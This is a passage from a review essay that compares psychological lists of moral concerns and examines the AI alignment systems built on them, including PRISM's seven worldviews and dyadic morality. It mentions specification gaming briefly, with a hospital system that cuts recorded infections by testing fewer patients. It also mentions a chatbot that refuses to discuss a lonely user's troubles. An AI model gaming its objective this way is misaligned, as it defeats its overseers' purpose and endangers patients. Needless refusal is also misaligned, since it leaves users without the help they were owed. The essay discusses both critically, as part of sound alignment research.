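To add an eighth item, Curry would need a cooperation problem with a different structure and its own solution. This test is clearer than the criteria for a foundation, but it leaves no separate place for a rule about food or sex that solves no cooperation problem, however strongly people feel about it. The total also depends on whether combinations are counted. In *Moral Molecules* (2021), Curry and colleagues proposed that the seven combine in pairs to give 21 compounds. Filial piety, for example, combines family values with deference.

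### Rai and Fiske's relationship types

Tage Rai and Alan Fiske think that people judge an act by the relationship in which it happens. Fiske had identified four types of relationship:

- In **communal sharing**, members treat each other as equivalent and give according to need.
- In **authority ranking**, those above lead and protect, and those below follow.
- In **equality matching**, people take turns and keep things even.
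- In **market pricing**, people compare costs and benefits as ratios, as with wages or prices.

Fiske linked the four types to four ways of measuring: sorting things into categories, putting them in order, comparing differences and comparing ratios. A fifth type would have to involve people comparing themselves in some other way.

A hospital with too few doses of a vaccine could give them to the nurses who need them most, let senior staff go first, draw lots, or allocate them by hours worked. Each rule fits one of Fiske's four types of relationship, and a nurse who thinks of the hospital as a family may find it insulting if doses are allocated by hours worked, the rule that suits a market. Haidt tried to merge these types with Shweder's ethics but found they didn't fit together neatly, because Shweder had classified moral talk and Fiske had classified relationships.

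### Schwartz's basic values

Shalom Schwartz's theory covers what people consider important in life, including things that have little to do with right and wrong. He derived ten values from people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and the need of their groups to survive. The values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people one is close to) and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare).

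Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) chose Schwartz's theory for AI in *Value FULCRA* because theories of morality mostly deal with how people treat others and leave out much of what people value. Schwartz arranged his values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as self-direction and conformity, opposite each other. Because the circle is continuous, the number of values depends on how finely a researcher divides it, and Schwartz later divided it into 19.

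### Where the lists disagree

The table below matches the lists concern by concern. The matches are approximate, and "none" means a theory has no item specifically for that concern.

| Concern | Shweder | Moral foundations | Morality as cooperation | Rai and Fiske | Schwartz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering and need | Autonomy | Care | Family values (relatives only) | Communal sharing | Benevolence, universalism |
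| Equal shares | Autonomy | Equality | Fairness | Equality matching | Universalism |
| Return for what one gives | Autonomy | Proportionality | Reciprocity | Equality matching, market pricing | None |
| Loyalty to a group | Community | Loyalty | Group loyalty | Communal sharing | Benevolence |
| Respect for rank | Community | Authority | Deference | Authority ranking | Conformity, tradition |
| Purity | Divinity | Purity | None | Communal sharing (keeping the group free of contamination) | Tradition, in part |
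| Liberty | Autonomy | Candidate only | None | None | Self-direction |
| Property | Autonomy (as a right) | Candidate only | Property | None | None |
| Bravery | None | None | Bravery | None | None |

Whether purity and bravery count as moral dimensions depends on how researchers choose the dimensions. Haidt and Joseph considered any problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly, including disease, so they included purity. Curry considers only problems of cooperation, so he leaves out purity but includes bravery as a way of settling contests. Moral foundations theory can still account for some brave acts, such as a soldier's self-sacrifice, under loyalty. The disagreement over property may end soon, since Atari and Haidt argued in 2023 that ownership may meet all five criteria for a foundation.

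Liberty is harder to place because its definition differs between theories. Schwartz's self-direction is a wish to choose one's own goals. The proposed liberty foundation is resentment of people who dominate others, and someone could feel that resentment strongly without caring much about independence.

A designer can't avoid these disagreements by combining every list, because a concern such as group loyalty would then count several times under different names.

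Deutchman and Yang (2026), in *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, observe that theorists broadly agree that there are several moral domains but disagree about how many, and describe the evidence for five foundations in particular as mixed. In their experiment, 535 people each rated eight behaviours from one of five categories (harm, fairness, generosity, purity and convention). People generally treated norms about harm as the most internalised, meaning followed for their own sake, and conventions as the least. So even if a list includes the right moral dimensions, people may not hold them all with the same conviction.

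### Theories that divide ways of judging

Two well-known theories are missing from the table because they don't sort moral concerns by topic. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory distinguishes quick emotional responses, which tend to support duty-based judgments, from slower deliberation, which tends to support utilitarian ones. Someone could respond either way to a question about harm, loyalty or property.

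The consequences-norms-inaction model, which Bertram Gawronski and colleagues published in 2017, separates three influences on a choice. A person who refuses to push the large man in front of the trolley may be following a norm against killing or may prefer to do nothing. To tell these apart, researchers use four versions of each dilemma. A norm either forbids or requires the act, and the act does either more good than harm or the reverse.

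The model assumes that consequences decide the choice with probability C. If they don't, norms decide it with probability N, and if neither does, the person does nothing with probability I. When a norm forbids an act whose benefits exceed its costs, the probability that the person does it is

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

When a norm forbids the act and its costs exceed its benefits, the consequences also count against it, so only the second term remains. The difference between the two probabilities is therefore C. Researchers estimate the three numbers together from the answers to all four versions.

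These theories can reveal something that the lists of perspectives miss, though they don't give a designer such a list. For example, a nurse might accept the risk of an infection that happens to her but refuse a smaller risk from an injection she would have to choose. That could be a preference for inaction, which no row of the table covers.

### The hospital question, foundation by foundation

Suppose a system uses the 2023 list of six foundations to help a hospital manager think about requiring nurses to be vaccinated. The manager probably knows already that care can count on either side. The other five raise considerations that she might not have thought of:

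- **Equality** counts against a rule for public-facing nurses only, since it treats colleagues differently.
- **Proportionality** counts against nurses who benefit from their colleagues' vaccinations without accepting the same burden. It also supports nurses who feel that working through the pandemic has earned them a say.
- **Loyalty** could lead a nurse to get vaccinated so that her team isn't short of staff, or to oppose a rule that would get her friends dismissed.
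- **Authority** supports the hospital's right to set rules, but a nurse may recognise a religious leader as a higher authority.
- **Purity** may explain an objection to putting an unwanted substance into the body, though disgust at infection could make another nurse want the vaccine.

The foundations are a better guide than a list of ethical theories to what nurses might say, even though most of the foundations can support either side.

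But the six foundations have no item for the most obvious objection a nurse may have, that her employer has no business forcing her. Liberty is only a candidate foundation, so the system would have to misclassify her objection as something else, such as purity. With Schwartz's values, it could classify the objection as self-direction. Morality as cooperation has no item for liberty either, unless one treats her body as her property. Whether the manager sees this objection could therefore depend on which list the designer picked.

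### AI systems built on the lists

*Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (Dognin, Rios and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at IBM around the original five foundations. The researchers trained a classifier for each foundation on people's judgments of everyday actions. They then used each classifier's score as the reward for training a separate copy of a 12-billion-parameter language model, which produced five "moral agents". All five agents answer each user question, and another model combines their answers according to the user's moral profile, a set of numbers for how strongly the user holds each value.

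Training raised the loyalty agent's average score for conforming to loyalty from 74% to 98%, and the care agent's score for care from 75% to 97%. The classifiers that produced these scores had also supplied the training rewards, so the scores show that the training worked, but not whether people would recognise the answers as loyal or caring. Dognin and colleagues also report each agent's score only for its own value, so their results don't show whether training for loyalty, for example, raised the score for care just as much. If it did, the five agents would not represent five different perspectives.

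They tested the whole system on questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of prompts and replies with moral annotations. The system's answers shared more words with the reference answers than any comparison model's answers did. However, the system had trained on thousands of answers from this collection, while the comparison models were given at most a few examples in a prompt.

Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu extended this approach in *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026). They also trained five agents, but then used a small language model to break the agents' answers into single moral claims. A classifier scored every pair of claims on each foundation, and an algorithm repeatedly combined the five sets of scores until they were nearly alike. The language model then turned the top-ranked pair into a reply. The method scored 0.910 for similarity in meaning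 to the reference answers, compared with 0.875 for the IBM system and 0.866 for the best single agent.

Much of this gain has little to do with combining moral perspectives. When Wu and colleagues picked a pair of claims at random, the score was still 0.883, higher than IBM's. They point out that the reference answers are usually short, which favours a system that replies with two brief claims. They did not have people judge the replies, but say future work will need to.

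They kept to five foundations because they are well established, and left out liberty because its status is still under discussion. They would add a value only if it contributed something different. That rule is sensible, but their measure of difference doesn't suit it well, because it sorts each set of scores from highest to lowest and compares the sorted lists. Suppose three pairs of claims score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for care, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for authority. The two foundations rank the pairs in opposite orders, but the sorted lists are identical, so the measured difference is zero.

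Yao and colleagues used Schwartz's values to describe a model's behaviour instead of training an agent for each value. They took 2,500 questions, most of which people had written to provoke harmful answers, with two answers to each. GPT-4 labelled whether each answer supported, opposed or was unrelated to each of 58 specific values, which the researchers then grouped into Schwartz's ten. They repeated the labelling with five different prompts, and three people with psychology degrees checked the answers whose labels were inconsistent. One question asked how much hitmen cost. An answer warning that hiring one is illegal supported conformity, security and benevolence. An answer listing prices opposed conformity and security but supported achievement, because it completed the task. A list of purely moral concerns would leave out achievement, although it is a large part of why a model might give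 such an answer.

They then trained smaller models to predict the labels. The best was right 83% of the time overall, 96% for tradition and 63% for benevolence. Values that rarely come up are easy to predict because "unrelated" is nearly always correct, so the overall figure overstates how well the model predicts. To align a system, a developer would choose a target for each of the ten values and train the system to give answers closer to those targets. The targets could come from experts, a survey of a country's population or a questionnaire that the user fills in. Yao and colleagues discuss these options but don't test which works best.

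*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that the appropriate norms for an AI system depend on its relationship with the user. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed, and it replies that it can't discuss his personal life. This reply would be a serious failure in a mental health app but could be reasonable from a maths tutor. The paper's model includes four functions that a relationship may serve. Care meets needs without expecting repayment, transaction keeps exchanges fair, hierarchy coordinates people with unequal authority, and mating covers finding and keeping sexual partners. Each type of relationship requires some of these functions and rules out others. Friends, for example, are supposed to care for each other without keeping track of who owes what.

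The model draws on several theories, including Fiske's work and morality as cooperation. In a US sample, the norms people held for different relationships predicted their moral judgments better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. That evidence concerns relationships between people, and Earp and colleagues leave open how far people will apply the same norms to AI.

For the hospital, this means that an AI system could need to behave differently in different roles, even with the same list of concerns. A system that helps the manager draft a policy should set out the objections to it, including those based on liberty. If the hospital gives its nurses a chatbot for health advice, a nurse who asks about side effects will expect care. Earp and colleagues point out that the company behind an AI system is also a party to the relationship, and here the hospital would be one too. The nurse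 might reasonably want to know whether the chatbot is advising her or helping her employer persuade her.

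## PRISM and its seven basis worldviews

Psychologists made the lists in the previous section to explain human judgment, and designers of AI systems borrowed them. Diamond's (2025) preprint *PRISM* (Perspective Reasoning for Integrated Synthesis and Mediation) proposes a list of seven "basis worldviews" specifically for AI systems. It gives a reason for choosing seven and argues that together they span human moral thinking.

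In linear algebra, a basis is a minimal set of vectors (lists of numbers) that can be combined to produce every vector in a space. Calling the seven worldviews a basis therefore implies that they are complete, so an eighth would add nothing, and independent, so dropping any of them would lose something. A designer with such a list wouldn't have to choose between moral foundations theory and morality as cooperation, or worry about counting loyalty twice.

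Diamond also hopes that the worldviews will reduce specification gaming, where a system satisfies the wording of its instructions but defeats their purpose. A hospital system told to lower the number of recorded infections could do so by testing fewer patients. An answer that has to make sense from several human standpoints is less likely to include such a trick.

### How six brain systems give seven worldviews

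Diamond uses three criteria to select six brain systems, which he calls core reflex generators. Each produces responses that a person can learn to override, and he argues that people override them in a fixed order, from the most basic to the most abstract. This gives seven stages, one before the first override and one after each of the six, and each stage is a worldview. The descriptions in the table are rough explanations of the names.

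| Overrides so far | Worldview | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Survival | Staying safe |
| 1 | Emotional | Feelings and attachments |
| 2 | Social | Belonging and shared rules |
| 3 | Rational | Evidence and consistent reasoning |
| 4 | Pluralistic | The possibility that several outlooks are valid |
| 5 | Narrative-integrated | Fitting conflicting outlooks into one coherent account |
| 6 | Nondual | Loosening the distinction between oneself and others |

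Like Greene's dual-process theory, these worldviews mostly distinguish ways of thinking. They are not ethical theories or moral dimensions, so there are no separate worldviews for fairness, purity or property. A nurse might think a vaccine mandate is unfair because she is angry about it, because her colleagues think so, or because she has compared it with the hospital's other rules. PRISM would treat these as different perspectives, whereas moral foundations theory would put all three under equality or proportionality.

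### The stage theories behind the sequence

Diamond draws on two psychologists who argued that people's thinking develops in stages. Lawrence Kohlberg asked people about dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford in order to save his dying wife. He scored the reasons they gave, whichever answer they chose. At the first of his six stages, people reason about punishment; at the second, about what they can get in exchange; at the third, mostly about other people's approval; at the fourth, mostly about law and social order; at the fifth, about rights and the rules a society could agree to; and at the sixth, about universal principles.

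Robert Kegan applied the idea of stages to how people understand themselves. In his terms, a person is "subject" to something they can't step back from, and it becomes "object" once they can examine it. Young children are subject to their impulses. Older children can control them but are subject to their needs and interests, and adolescents typically become subject to what other people expect of them. Many adults learn to judge those expectations by their own values, and a few learn to question those values too. Each step resembles one of PRISM's overrides, because the earlier response is still there but no longer determines what the person does.

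There is some evidence for an order of this kind. Kohlberg's group interviewed the same boys repeatedly over about 20 years and found that they generally moved up one stage at a time and rarely went back. But this is evidence about how people justify their answers and doesn't show that six brain systems come under control in the same order. Kohlberg's group also found so few people at the sixth stage that they dropped it from their scoring manual. The last worldviews in PRISM's sequence may be just as rare in ordinary people.

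Kohlberg believed that later stages were better ways to reason about morality. Diamond denies that PRISM's later worldviews are superior to the earlier ones, and there is a good case for this view. Fear can alert someone to a danger that their reasoning missed, and a nurse may be right to distrust her employer.

Keeping the procedure equally neutral is harder. PRISM has to combine seven answers into one, and it does this by recognising that several outlooks may be valid and then fitting them together, which is characteristic of the pluralistic and narrative-integrated worldviews. A survival-focused answer can influence the result, but a process that resembles those later worldviews determines its weight.

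### Are the seven complete?

Each worldview can be written as six digits, one for each system, with 0 for a system that still drives the person's response and 1 for a system the person has overridden. The survival worldview is 000000, the emotional worldview is 100000, the next is 110000, and so on up to 111111. If people could override the systems in any combination, there would be 64 possible states, but the fixed order allows only seven.

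The number seven therefore depends on the six systems coming under control in a single fixed order. If two neighbouring systems could come under control in either order, there would be eight states. If the six systems formed two separate sequences of three, there would be 16, because a person could be at any of four points in each sequence. Even if brain imaging confirmed that moral judgment involves all six systems, it wouldn't by itself show that people override them in a single sequence.

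Everyday cases seem not to follow the order. A nurse might understand the statistics on vaccine safety and resist pressure from her friends, but still be too frightened of needles to have the injection. She seems to have overridden some of the later systems but not one of the earliest. A defender of PRISM could reply that the order describes how people develop lasting abilities, and that anyone can slip back briefly. That may be true of her development, but her view of the mandate still combines parts of several worldviews, and PRISM would have to reconstruct it from its seven.

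The number of worldviews also depends on the number of systems, and a seventh system would add an eighth worldview. Diamond calls his selection of six systems "neither minimal nor exhaustive", yet claims that the seven worldviews are complete if the architecture holds. Both can be true only if "complete" means that the list includes every stage that these six systems allow in this order. So the argument doesn't show that seven worldviews cover human moral thinking, which is what a designer would want to know.

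One reader of Diamond's forum post about *PRISM* asked, "Why those seven, and no others?" The reader had assumed that the list came from the author's intuition, and was impressed to find that it was based on a theory of the brain. The reader thought the principles were specific enough that an automated process could follow them and arrive at a version of PRISM, and compared this to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

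A critic can dispute each step of PRISM's derivation, which is an advantage over a list chosen simply because it seems plausible. But someone would have to specify how finely an automated process should divide the brain into systems, and a different division would produce a different number of worldviews.

### Are they independent?

Diamond supports the claim that the seven worldviews are independent by analogy with vectors, but doesn't measure their independence. Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are independent, but adding (1, 1) makes the set dependent, because (1, 1) is the sum of the other two.

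A designer needs to know whether the seven worldviews lead to different advice, and the analogy to a basis in linear algebra can't establish that. If we treat the switch settings as lists of six numbers, the seven lists can't all be linearly independent, and the survival worldview, 000000, is zero times any of the others. If we put an extra 1 at the front of every list, all seven become independent, although the worldviews themselves haven't changed.

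She could test that directly by having a system score the options in several hundred moral problems from each worldview, then trying to predict each worldview's scores from the other six. If the pluralistic scores were always close to the average of the other six, the pluralistic worldview would add very little. There is some reason to expect overlap, since neighbouring worldviews in the sequence differ by a single override.

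### Five phases from seven answers to one

PRISM's prototype is a chain of prompts to a language model, in which the output of each phase becomes part of the input to the next:

1. The model answers the user's question separately from each of the seven worldviews.
2. It combines the seven answers into a first, balanced response.
3. It looks for conflicts that remain between this response and the worldviews.
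4. It proposes ways to mediate those conflicts.
5. It writes a final answer that takes the mediation into account.

The prototype records the assumptions and trade-offs at each phase. The worldviews exist only as descriptions in prompts. One reader of the forum post wondered how PRISM reproduces the nondual state, which the reader associated with reduced activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions involved in thinking about oneself. A model can follow a prompt to write as if from that state without any part of it working like that network.

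Diamond prints the output phase by phase for some cases, including a vaccine mandate. A chain like this could also handle the question about the hospital's nurses. The survival answer might be a full requirement, because it protects patients, and the emotional answer might focus on how frightened some nurses are. The social answer might be that dismissals would divide the staff, while the rational answer might depend on how well the vaccine prevents transmission. The first synthesis could be a requirement for public-facing nurses only.

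The third phase might then reveal that the policy leaves out a nurse who works with the public and has a religious objection. Mediation could add an exemption with regular testing, or a transfer to other work. A single prompt asking for a balanced answer might miss the objection, because it is easiest to notice once there is a specific policy. Revising a specific policy in response to objections is the most attractive part of the design, and it doesn't depend on having exactly seven worldviews.

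The order of the phases also has a drawback. Once the model has written a compromise, mediation tends to mean adjusting it, and a user who reads only the final answer may not realise that one worldview's answer was to let each nurse decide. The seven initial answers are closer than the final one to what Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism. A hospital manager who wants to understand the disagreement might learn more from the record than from the final answer.

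### What Pareto optimality does and doesn't protect

PRISM balances the worldviews with what Diamond calls a Pareto-inspired scheme. An option is Pareto optimal if no available alternative is better from one perspective without being worse from another. According to the forum post, this is meant to avoid favouring one perspective at the unfair expense of the rest.

Suppose that the hospital scores its three options from two perspectives, the survival worldview and the pluralistic worldview. The numbers are invented:

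| Option | Survival | Pluralistic |
|---|---|---|
| Require all nurses | 10 | 0 |
| Require public-facing nurses only | 6 | 6 |
| Let each nurse decide | 0 | 10 |

All three options are Pareto optimal. Moving from the first to the second gains 6 points from the pluralistic perspective but loses 4 from the survival perspective, and every other move also involves a loss. The rule would eliminate a fourth option with scores of (5, 5), because (6, 6) is better from both perspectives. But it allows (10, 0), which scores nothing from the pluralistic perspective, so Pareto optimality doesn't protect a neglected perspective.

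PRISM needs a further rule to select the compromise. *The Specification Trap* raises this difficulty for any system that has to act on several values. PRISM could choose the option whose lowest score is highest, which is (6, 6). Adding up the scores gives the same result here, because 12 is more than 10. The two rules give different results if the compromise is less attractive. A compromise with scores of (4, 4) is still Pareto optimal and still has the highest minimum, but its total is only 8, so adding up the scores would favour one of the extremes. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because for any weights that add up to 1, the compromise scores 4 and at least one extreme scores 5 or more.

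The Pareto rule avoids the problem of scale that affects maximising expected choiceworthiness, because multiplying all the survival scores by 100 doesn't change which options are Pareto optimal. But both rules that could choose between those options compare scores across worldviews, so the problem returns when PRISM has to recommend one of them.

Pareto optimality becomes a weaker rule as perspectives are added. Suppose two options get random scores with no ties, and the perspectives are unrelated. With two perspectives, half of the time one option will be better from both, so the rule can eliminate the other. With seven perspectives, this happens only about 1.6% of the time. So if the seven worldviews are as independent as Diamond supposes, Pareto optimality will rarely narrow the choice by much.

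So in practice, the language model makes most of the decision when it writes the syntheses and mediates the conflicts. Its own tendencies affect how much weight it gives to the considerations it draws from the seven worldviews. It may do this sensibly, but what it treats as a fair compromise comes from its training, including the post-training that can push models towards majority opinions.

### The evidence that PRISM works

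Diamond supports the framework with example outputs from the prototype. They cover classic alignment problems and practical subjects such as public health, workplace automation and education, and some appear beside answers from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. In a comparison about chess, the full output in the appendix is messier than the summary in the main text. The examples show that the prompt chain runs and produces readable reasoning, but Diamond designed the framework and also presented and interpreted the examples. They don't measure how often PRISM gives a better answer.

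There seem to be no independent or quantitative tests since then. One reader of the forum post tried the interactive demo and wrote that it felt like talking to a reflective person and that some answers were nearly profound. This is an encouraging sign about the writing, but a fluent answer can still leave out the view that matters to a particular nurse.

A comparison with a single answer from GPT-4o also can't show that the seven worldviews caused any improvement. PRISM gives a model several chances to generate, criticise and revise its answer, which could improve the answer regardless of which perspectives it uses. A fairer test would give the same model the same number of steps but replace the worldviews with the six moral foundations, seven invented characters, or just an instruction to think of seven different viewpoints. People who didn't know which system had produced each answer could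 then judge them. Researchers could also count how many of the views people actually hold appear in each answer, using a benchmark like the one Poole-Dayan and colleagues developed.

Diamond acknowledges several limits. He presents it as a hypothesis that each worldview captures a distinct dimension of moral thinking, and leaves real-world deployment and formal verification to future work. Reliable use also depends on an outside check of the context the system receives. If a manager wrongly states in the prompt that the vaccine prevents all transmission, all seven answers will start from that mistake, and their agreement could make the recommendation look better supported than it is.

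## Perceived harm as the single dimension behind moral judgment

The American psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues think it is a mistake to divide moral thinking into parts, as PRISM and the psychologists' lists do. According to their theory, dyadic morality, people have one mental template for wrongdoing, in which an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The more closely an act seems to fit the template, the more strongly people condemn it. If this theory is right, the five foundations and the seven kinds of cooperation are not separate parts of the mind.

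### One template and many values

Gray's group thinks that people morally condemn an act when it breaks a norm, they feel bad about it, and they perceive harm. The first two aren't enough. A man who spits in his own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but few of them would think he deserves punishment. If he spits in someone else's soup, there is a victim, and the act seems immoral.

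"Harm" here requires an agent with intentions, a victim who can suffer, and damage that the agent causes. An earthquake injures people but does no harm in this sense, because it has no intentions. Each element comes in degrees, so the theory predicts that condemnation does too. People strongly condemn a chief executive who hits a two-year-old, but they hardly blame a one-year-old who squashes an ant, because one-year-olds can't plan much and ants don't seem to feel much. People are also more lenient when the causal link is less obvious, as when a drug company raises a price through an intermediary instead of directly.

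The theory allows for many values because it defines harm by what the person judging perceives. One of Shweder's Indian cases is an eldest son who eats chicken after his father's funeral. An outsider sees no victim, but Brahmins who believe the son's vegetarian diet purifies his father's soul think eating the chicken condemns the father to suffer. Gray and Pratt (2025), in *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, review ethnography and experiments and find this pattern in both. The elements of harm (intention, causation and suffering) are universal, while culture influences where people see them.

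Gray accepts that loyalty and purity are real values, but denies that each has its own mental mechanism that can produce condemnation when nobody perceives harm. On this view, a list of foundations names kinds of values without explaining how people make moral judgments. The theory sets no limit on the number of values, because agents, victims and kinds of damage can combine in endless ways.

*Moralization and harmification* also states that seeing an act as harmful makes it seem wrong, and that judging it wrong makes it seem harmful. A child whose parents say that an act is wrong may start to notice victims, which makes the act seem worse. This feedback could help explain how moral disputes escalate, but it makes the theory harder to test, because either effect could produce a correlation between perceived harm and condemnation.

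### Do people see victims in "harmless" wrongs?

Haidt's early research used stories written to have no victim, such as one about a family that eats its dead dog. Many people condemned the acts anyway. When they said someone would get hurt, Haidt thought they were inventing a victim to justify an intuition they already had.

Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward tested this explanation in 2014. If people invent victims afterwards, this should take effort, so people in a hurry should report fewer victims. Instead, people under time pressure saw more victims in supposedly harmless acts than people who could take their time. The researchers concluded that people perceive harm automatically and that deciding an act is harmless takes effort.

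The result is good evidence against slow rationalisation, but it doesn't show that people perceived harm first. They may have sensed at once that an act was wrong and then filled in a victim almost as quickly, as the second principle predicts.

Researchers also dispute whether perceived harm explains the judgments of people who say that consequences don't matter to them. Scott, Inbar and Rozin reported in 2016 that most opponents of genetically modified food were absolutely opposed to it and insensitive to its consequences. *No absolutism here* (2016), a reply to that study, reports that perceived harm predicted opposition better than disgust did in the same data, even among these absolutists. So a nurse who says that no evidence could persuade her to have a vaccine may still be worried about what it would do to her.

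### Is impurity just odd, mild harm?

Gray and Keeney argued in 2015 that earlier comparisons of purity and harm were unfair because the harm scenarios described acts like murder, while the purity scenarios described stranger and less serious acts, like masturbating with a dead chicken. When they used more ordinary scenarios, the differences in how people judged the two kinds of act disappeared. *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a 2015 post by Schein and Gray on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, adds that ratings of harm and impurity correlated at 0.87, so either rating accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the other.

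The point about unfair comparisons is convincing. The correlation is weaker evidence, because people rating acts that range from trivial to terrible may give the terrible ones high scores on every negative scale, whatever it is supposed to measure.

Rottman and Young (2019) found that people's judgments of harmful acts, such as violence, depended heavily on how often the act happened and how large it was, but their judgments of impure acts, such as sacrilege, hardly changed with either. This difference is harder to explain away, because if all condemnation comes from perceived harm, more harm should make any act worse. The strangeness of impure acts doesn't seem to be the cause, since people also pay attention to size when they judge strange harmful acts. A defender of dyadic morality could reply that a single sacrilege defiles a soul completely, so repeating it adds no harm, but would need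 to show that the people making these judgments believe this.

### Do liberals and conservatives see different victims?

Schein and Gray ran seven experiments in 2015 to test whether liberals and conservatives use the same template. In one of them, participants rated the immorality of short descriptions of acts that were harmful, unfair, disobedient, disloyal or impure. The two groups differed significantly in only 12% of analyses, and those differences were small. When Schein and Gray asked people for an example of something morally wrong, more than 90% named a harm such as murder or abuse.

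Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto criticised these experiments in a reply, also published by SPSP. The samples had only 79 to 111 people, and Schein and Gray had counted moderates as conservatives, which would make any difference between liberals and conservatives look smaller. The small samples are a serious problem because an experiment with 50 people in each group, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, would detect a true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation only about 24% of the time. The examples people gave don't settle the matter either. People might think of a harmful act first when asked for an example of a wrong, just as they might think of an apple when asked for a fruit, even if not every wrong is a kind of harm.

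More recent research uses larger samples and tries to explain why people with the same template would disagree. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, 2026; manuscript circulated in 2025), which Gray co-authored, proposes that people make different "assumptions of vulnerability". Americans rated, from 1 to 5, how far various people and things are especially vulnerable to harm, mistreatment and victimisation.

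In one study, 400 people judged six scenarios. Liberals typically condemn three of them, such as detaining immigrants at the border, and conservatives typically condemn the other three, such as burning the American flag. Political orientation alone accounted for 31% of the variation in judgments of the first three and 21% for the other three. Adding the vulnerability ratings raised these figures to 42% and 31%, but orientation still predicted judgments, so beliefs about who is vulnerable explain only part of the political disagreement. Under the theory, disagreement about who does harm may also contribute. Womick says in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) that the team is now studying this.

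A study of 932 people grouped possible victims into four clusters. Liberals rated the environment and marginalised groups, such as immigrants and transgender people, as more vulnerable than conservatives did. Conservatives gave higher ratings to the powerful, such as police officers and business leaders, and to the divine, meaning God, Jesus and the Bible. People at both political extremes rated immigrants as more vulnerable than chief executives, but the difference was much larger for liberals. Womick and colleagues call the four clusters ad hoc and don't claim that they correspond to anything separate in the mind.

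In the same study, after accounting for political orientation and scores on a moral foundations questionnaire, vulnerability ratings explained an extra 10% of the variation in judgments about harming the environment, 5% for marginalised groups, 4% for the divine and 2% for the powerful. The ratings therefore added least for the divine and the powerful, the targets that purity and authority are supposed to cover. According to the abstract, assumptions of vulnerability explain the link between ideology and moral judgment "usually better than moral foundations". Dolan reports that in a direct comparison using eight political issues, these assumptions were much stronger predictors than moral foundations for issues involving the environment and marginalised groups.

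The study also found a correlation of 0.56 between conservatism and support for loyalty, authority and purity, a much stronger relationship than the 2015 experiments suggested. Womick and colleagues think the questionnaire exaggerates this relationship because its questions are about targets that conservatives favour, for example loyalty to preachers but not to union leaders.

The team also ran an experiment, because correlations can't show that beliefs about vulnerability cause condemnation. They gave 506 people a story about a rich executive who refuses to give money to a homeless man. People who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged the refusal less harshly, and people who wrote about the homeless man's vulnerability judged it more harshly. This is the best evidence for the first principle, that perceived harm causes condemnation. But moral foundations theory would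 also predict this result, because the homeless man's need is a matter of care. The same result with an impure act would be more informative.

### Could the theory ever fail?

Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) objected that dyadic morality seems to make harm part of the meaning of morality, so that no act can offend people morally unless they think someone suffers. Haidt, Graham and Ditto develop the objection in their post, saying that Gray's group stretches "harm" to include offences against groups, institutions and souls. Impurity is then harm to the soul, and disrespect is harm to authority. If anything people condemn counts as harmful, no experiment could provide evidence against the theory. The theory would also still not explain why conservatives see harm where liberals don't.

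They also distinguish a strong claim, that all moral judgment reduces to perceived harm, from a weak one, that harm is the most common or important concern. They accept the weak claim and think the experiments support it, but they say Gray's group then asserts the strong one. They say it does so by attacking a version of moral foundations theory that nobody holds, in which each foundation is a completely separate mechanism. In the theory they do hold, the foundations can overlap, so it isn't surprising if people also find an impure act harmful.

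Gray's group answers that harm has a definite structure and that researchers can find out whether people perceive it by asking them. On this view, researchers who called acts harmless were imposing their own beliefs. Someone who expects gay marriage to send people to hell sees terrible suffering in it, even if a secular psychologist sees none. Womick and colleagues also argue that moral foundations research is itself circular, because it measures concern for purity partly by asking for judgments about sex and religion, then uses the scores to explain judgments about sex and religion. A belief that someone is vulnerable isn't a moral judgment, so using it to explain one isn't circular.

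This is a good answer in principle, but their questionnaire doesn't fully follow it. Two of its three questions ask about "mistreatment" and "victimization", which are already moral words. This matters in another of their studies, where 396 people gave children an average vulnerability rating of 4.60, the flag and the Bible 2.38, and a frying pan and a block of concrete 1.36. Their average ratings for how alive these things are were 4.86, 1.40 and 1.06. Conservatives rated the flag and the Bible higher on both scales, which fits the theory. But participants generally rated these two objects as much more vulnerable than alive. Some may have meant only that people do burn flags and that doing so is wrong.

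A better test would measure perceived harm without using moral words, then change that perception. Suppose researchers find people who condemn burning a Bible in private, and convince some of them that nobody is worse off, including God and the person who burns it. Dyadic morality predicts that their condemnation will fall about as far as their perception of harm does. Moral foundations theory predicts that much of the condemnation will remain, even in people who sincerely see no victim. The test would be difficult to run because people who still feel that the act is wrong will tend to find new victims. The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as seeing a victim, or defenders of dyadic morality could always say that the harm was there but went unnoticed.

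Kürthy argues that a harmful action seems wrong only when people think it is unjust, so both sides could be wrong about what makes harm matter. For example, patients don't usually condemn a dentist for knowingly causing them pain. Other experiments have found that a sense of injustice strongly predicts condemnation, and that impurity and disrespect for authority make smaller but substantial contributions.

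### Representing beliefs about harm in an AI system

If dyadic morality is right, a pluralistic system should represent what people believe about who can be harmed, by whom and how. Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues at IBM (2025) take this view in *Scopes of Alignment*. They prefer dyadic morality because it attributes moral differences to differences in perception, such as whether people see unborn children as vulnerable victims, see AI systems as intentional agents, or believe that saying a mantra can cause damage. They also think that alignment has focused on the agent's point of view and neglected what the people affected would want. One of them, Djallel Bouneffouf, also helped to build a system with five agents for five moral foundations.

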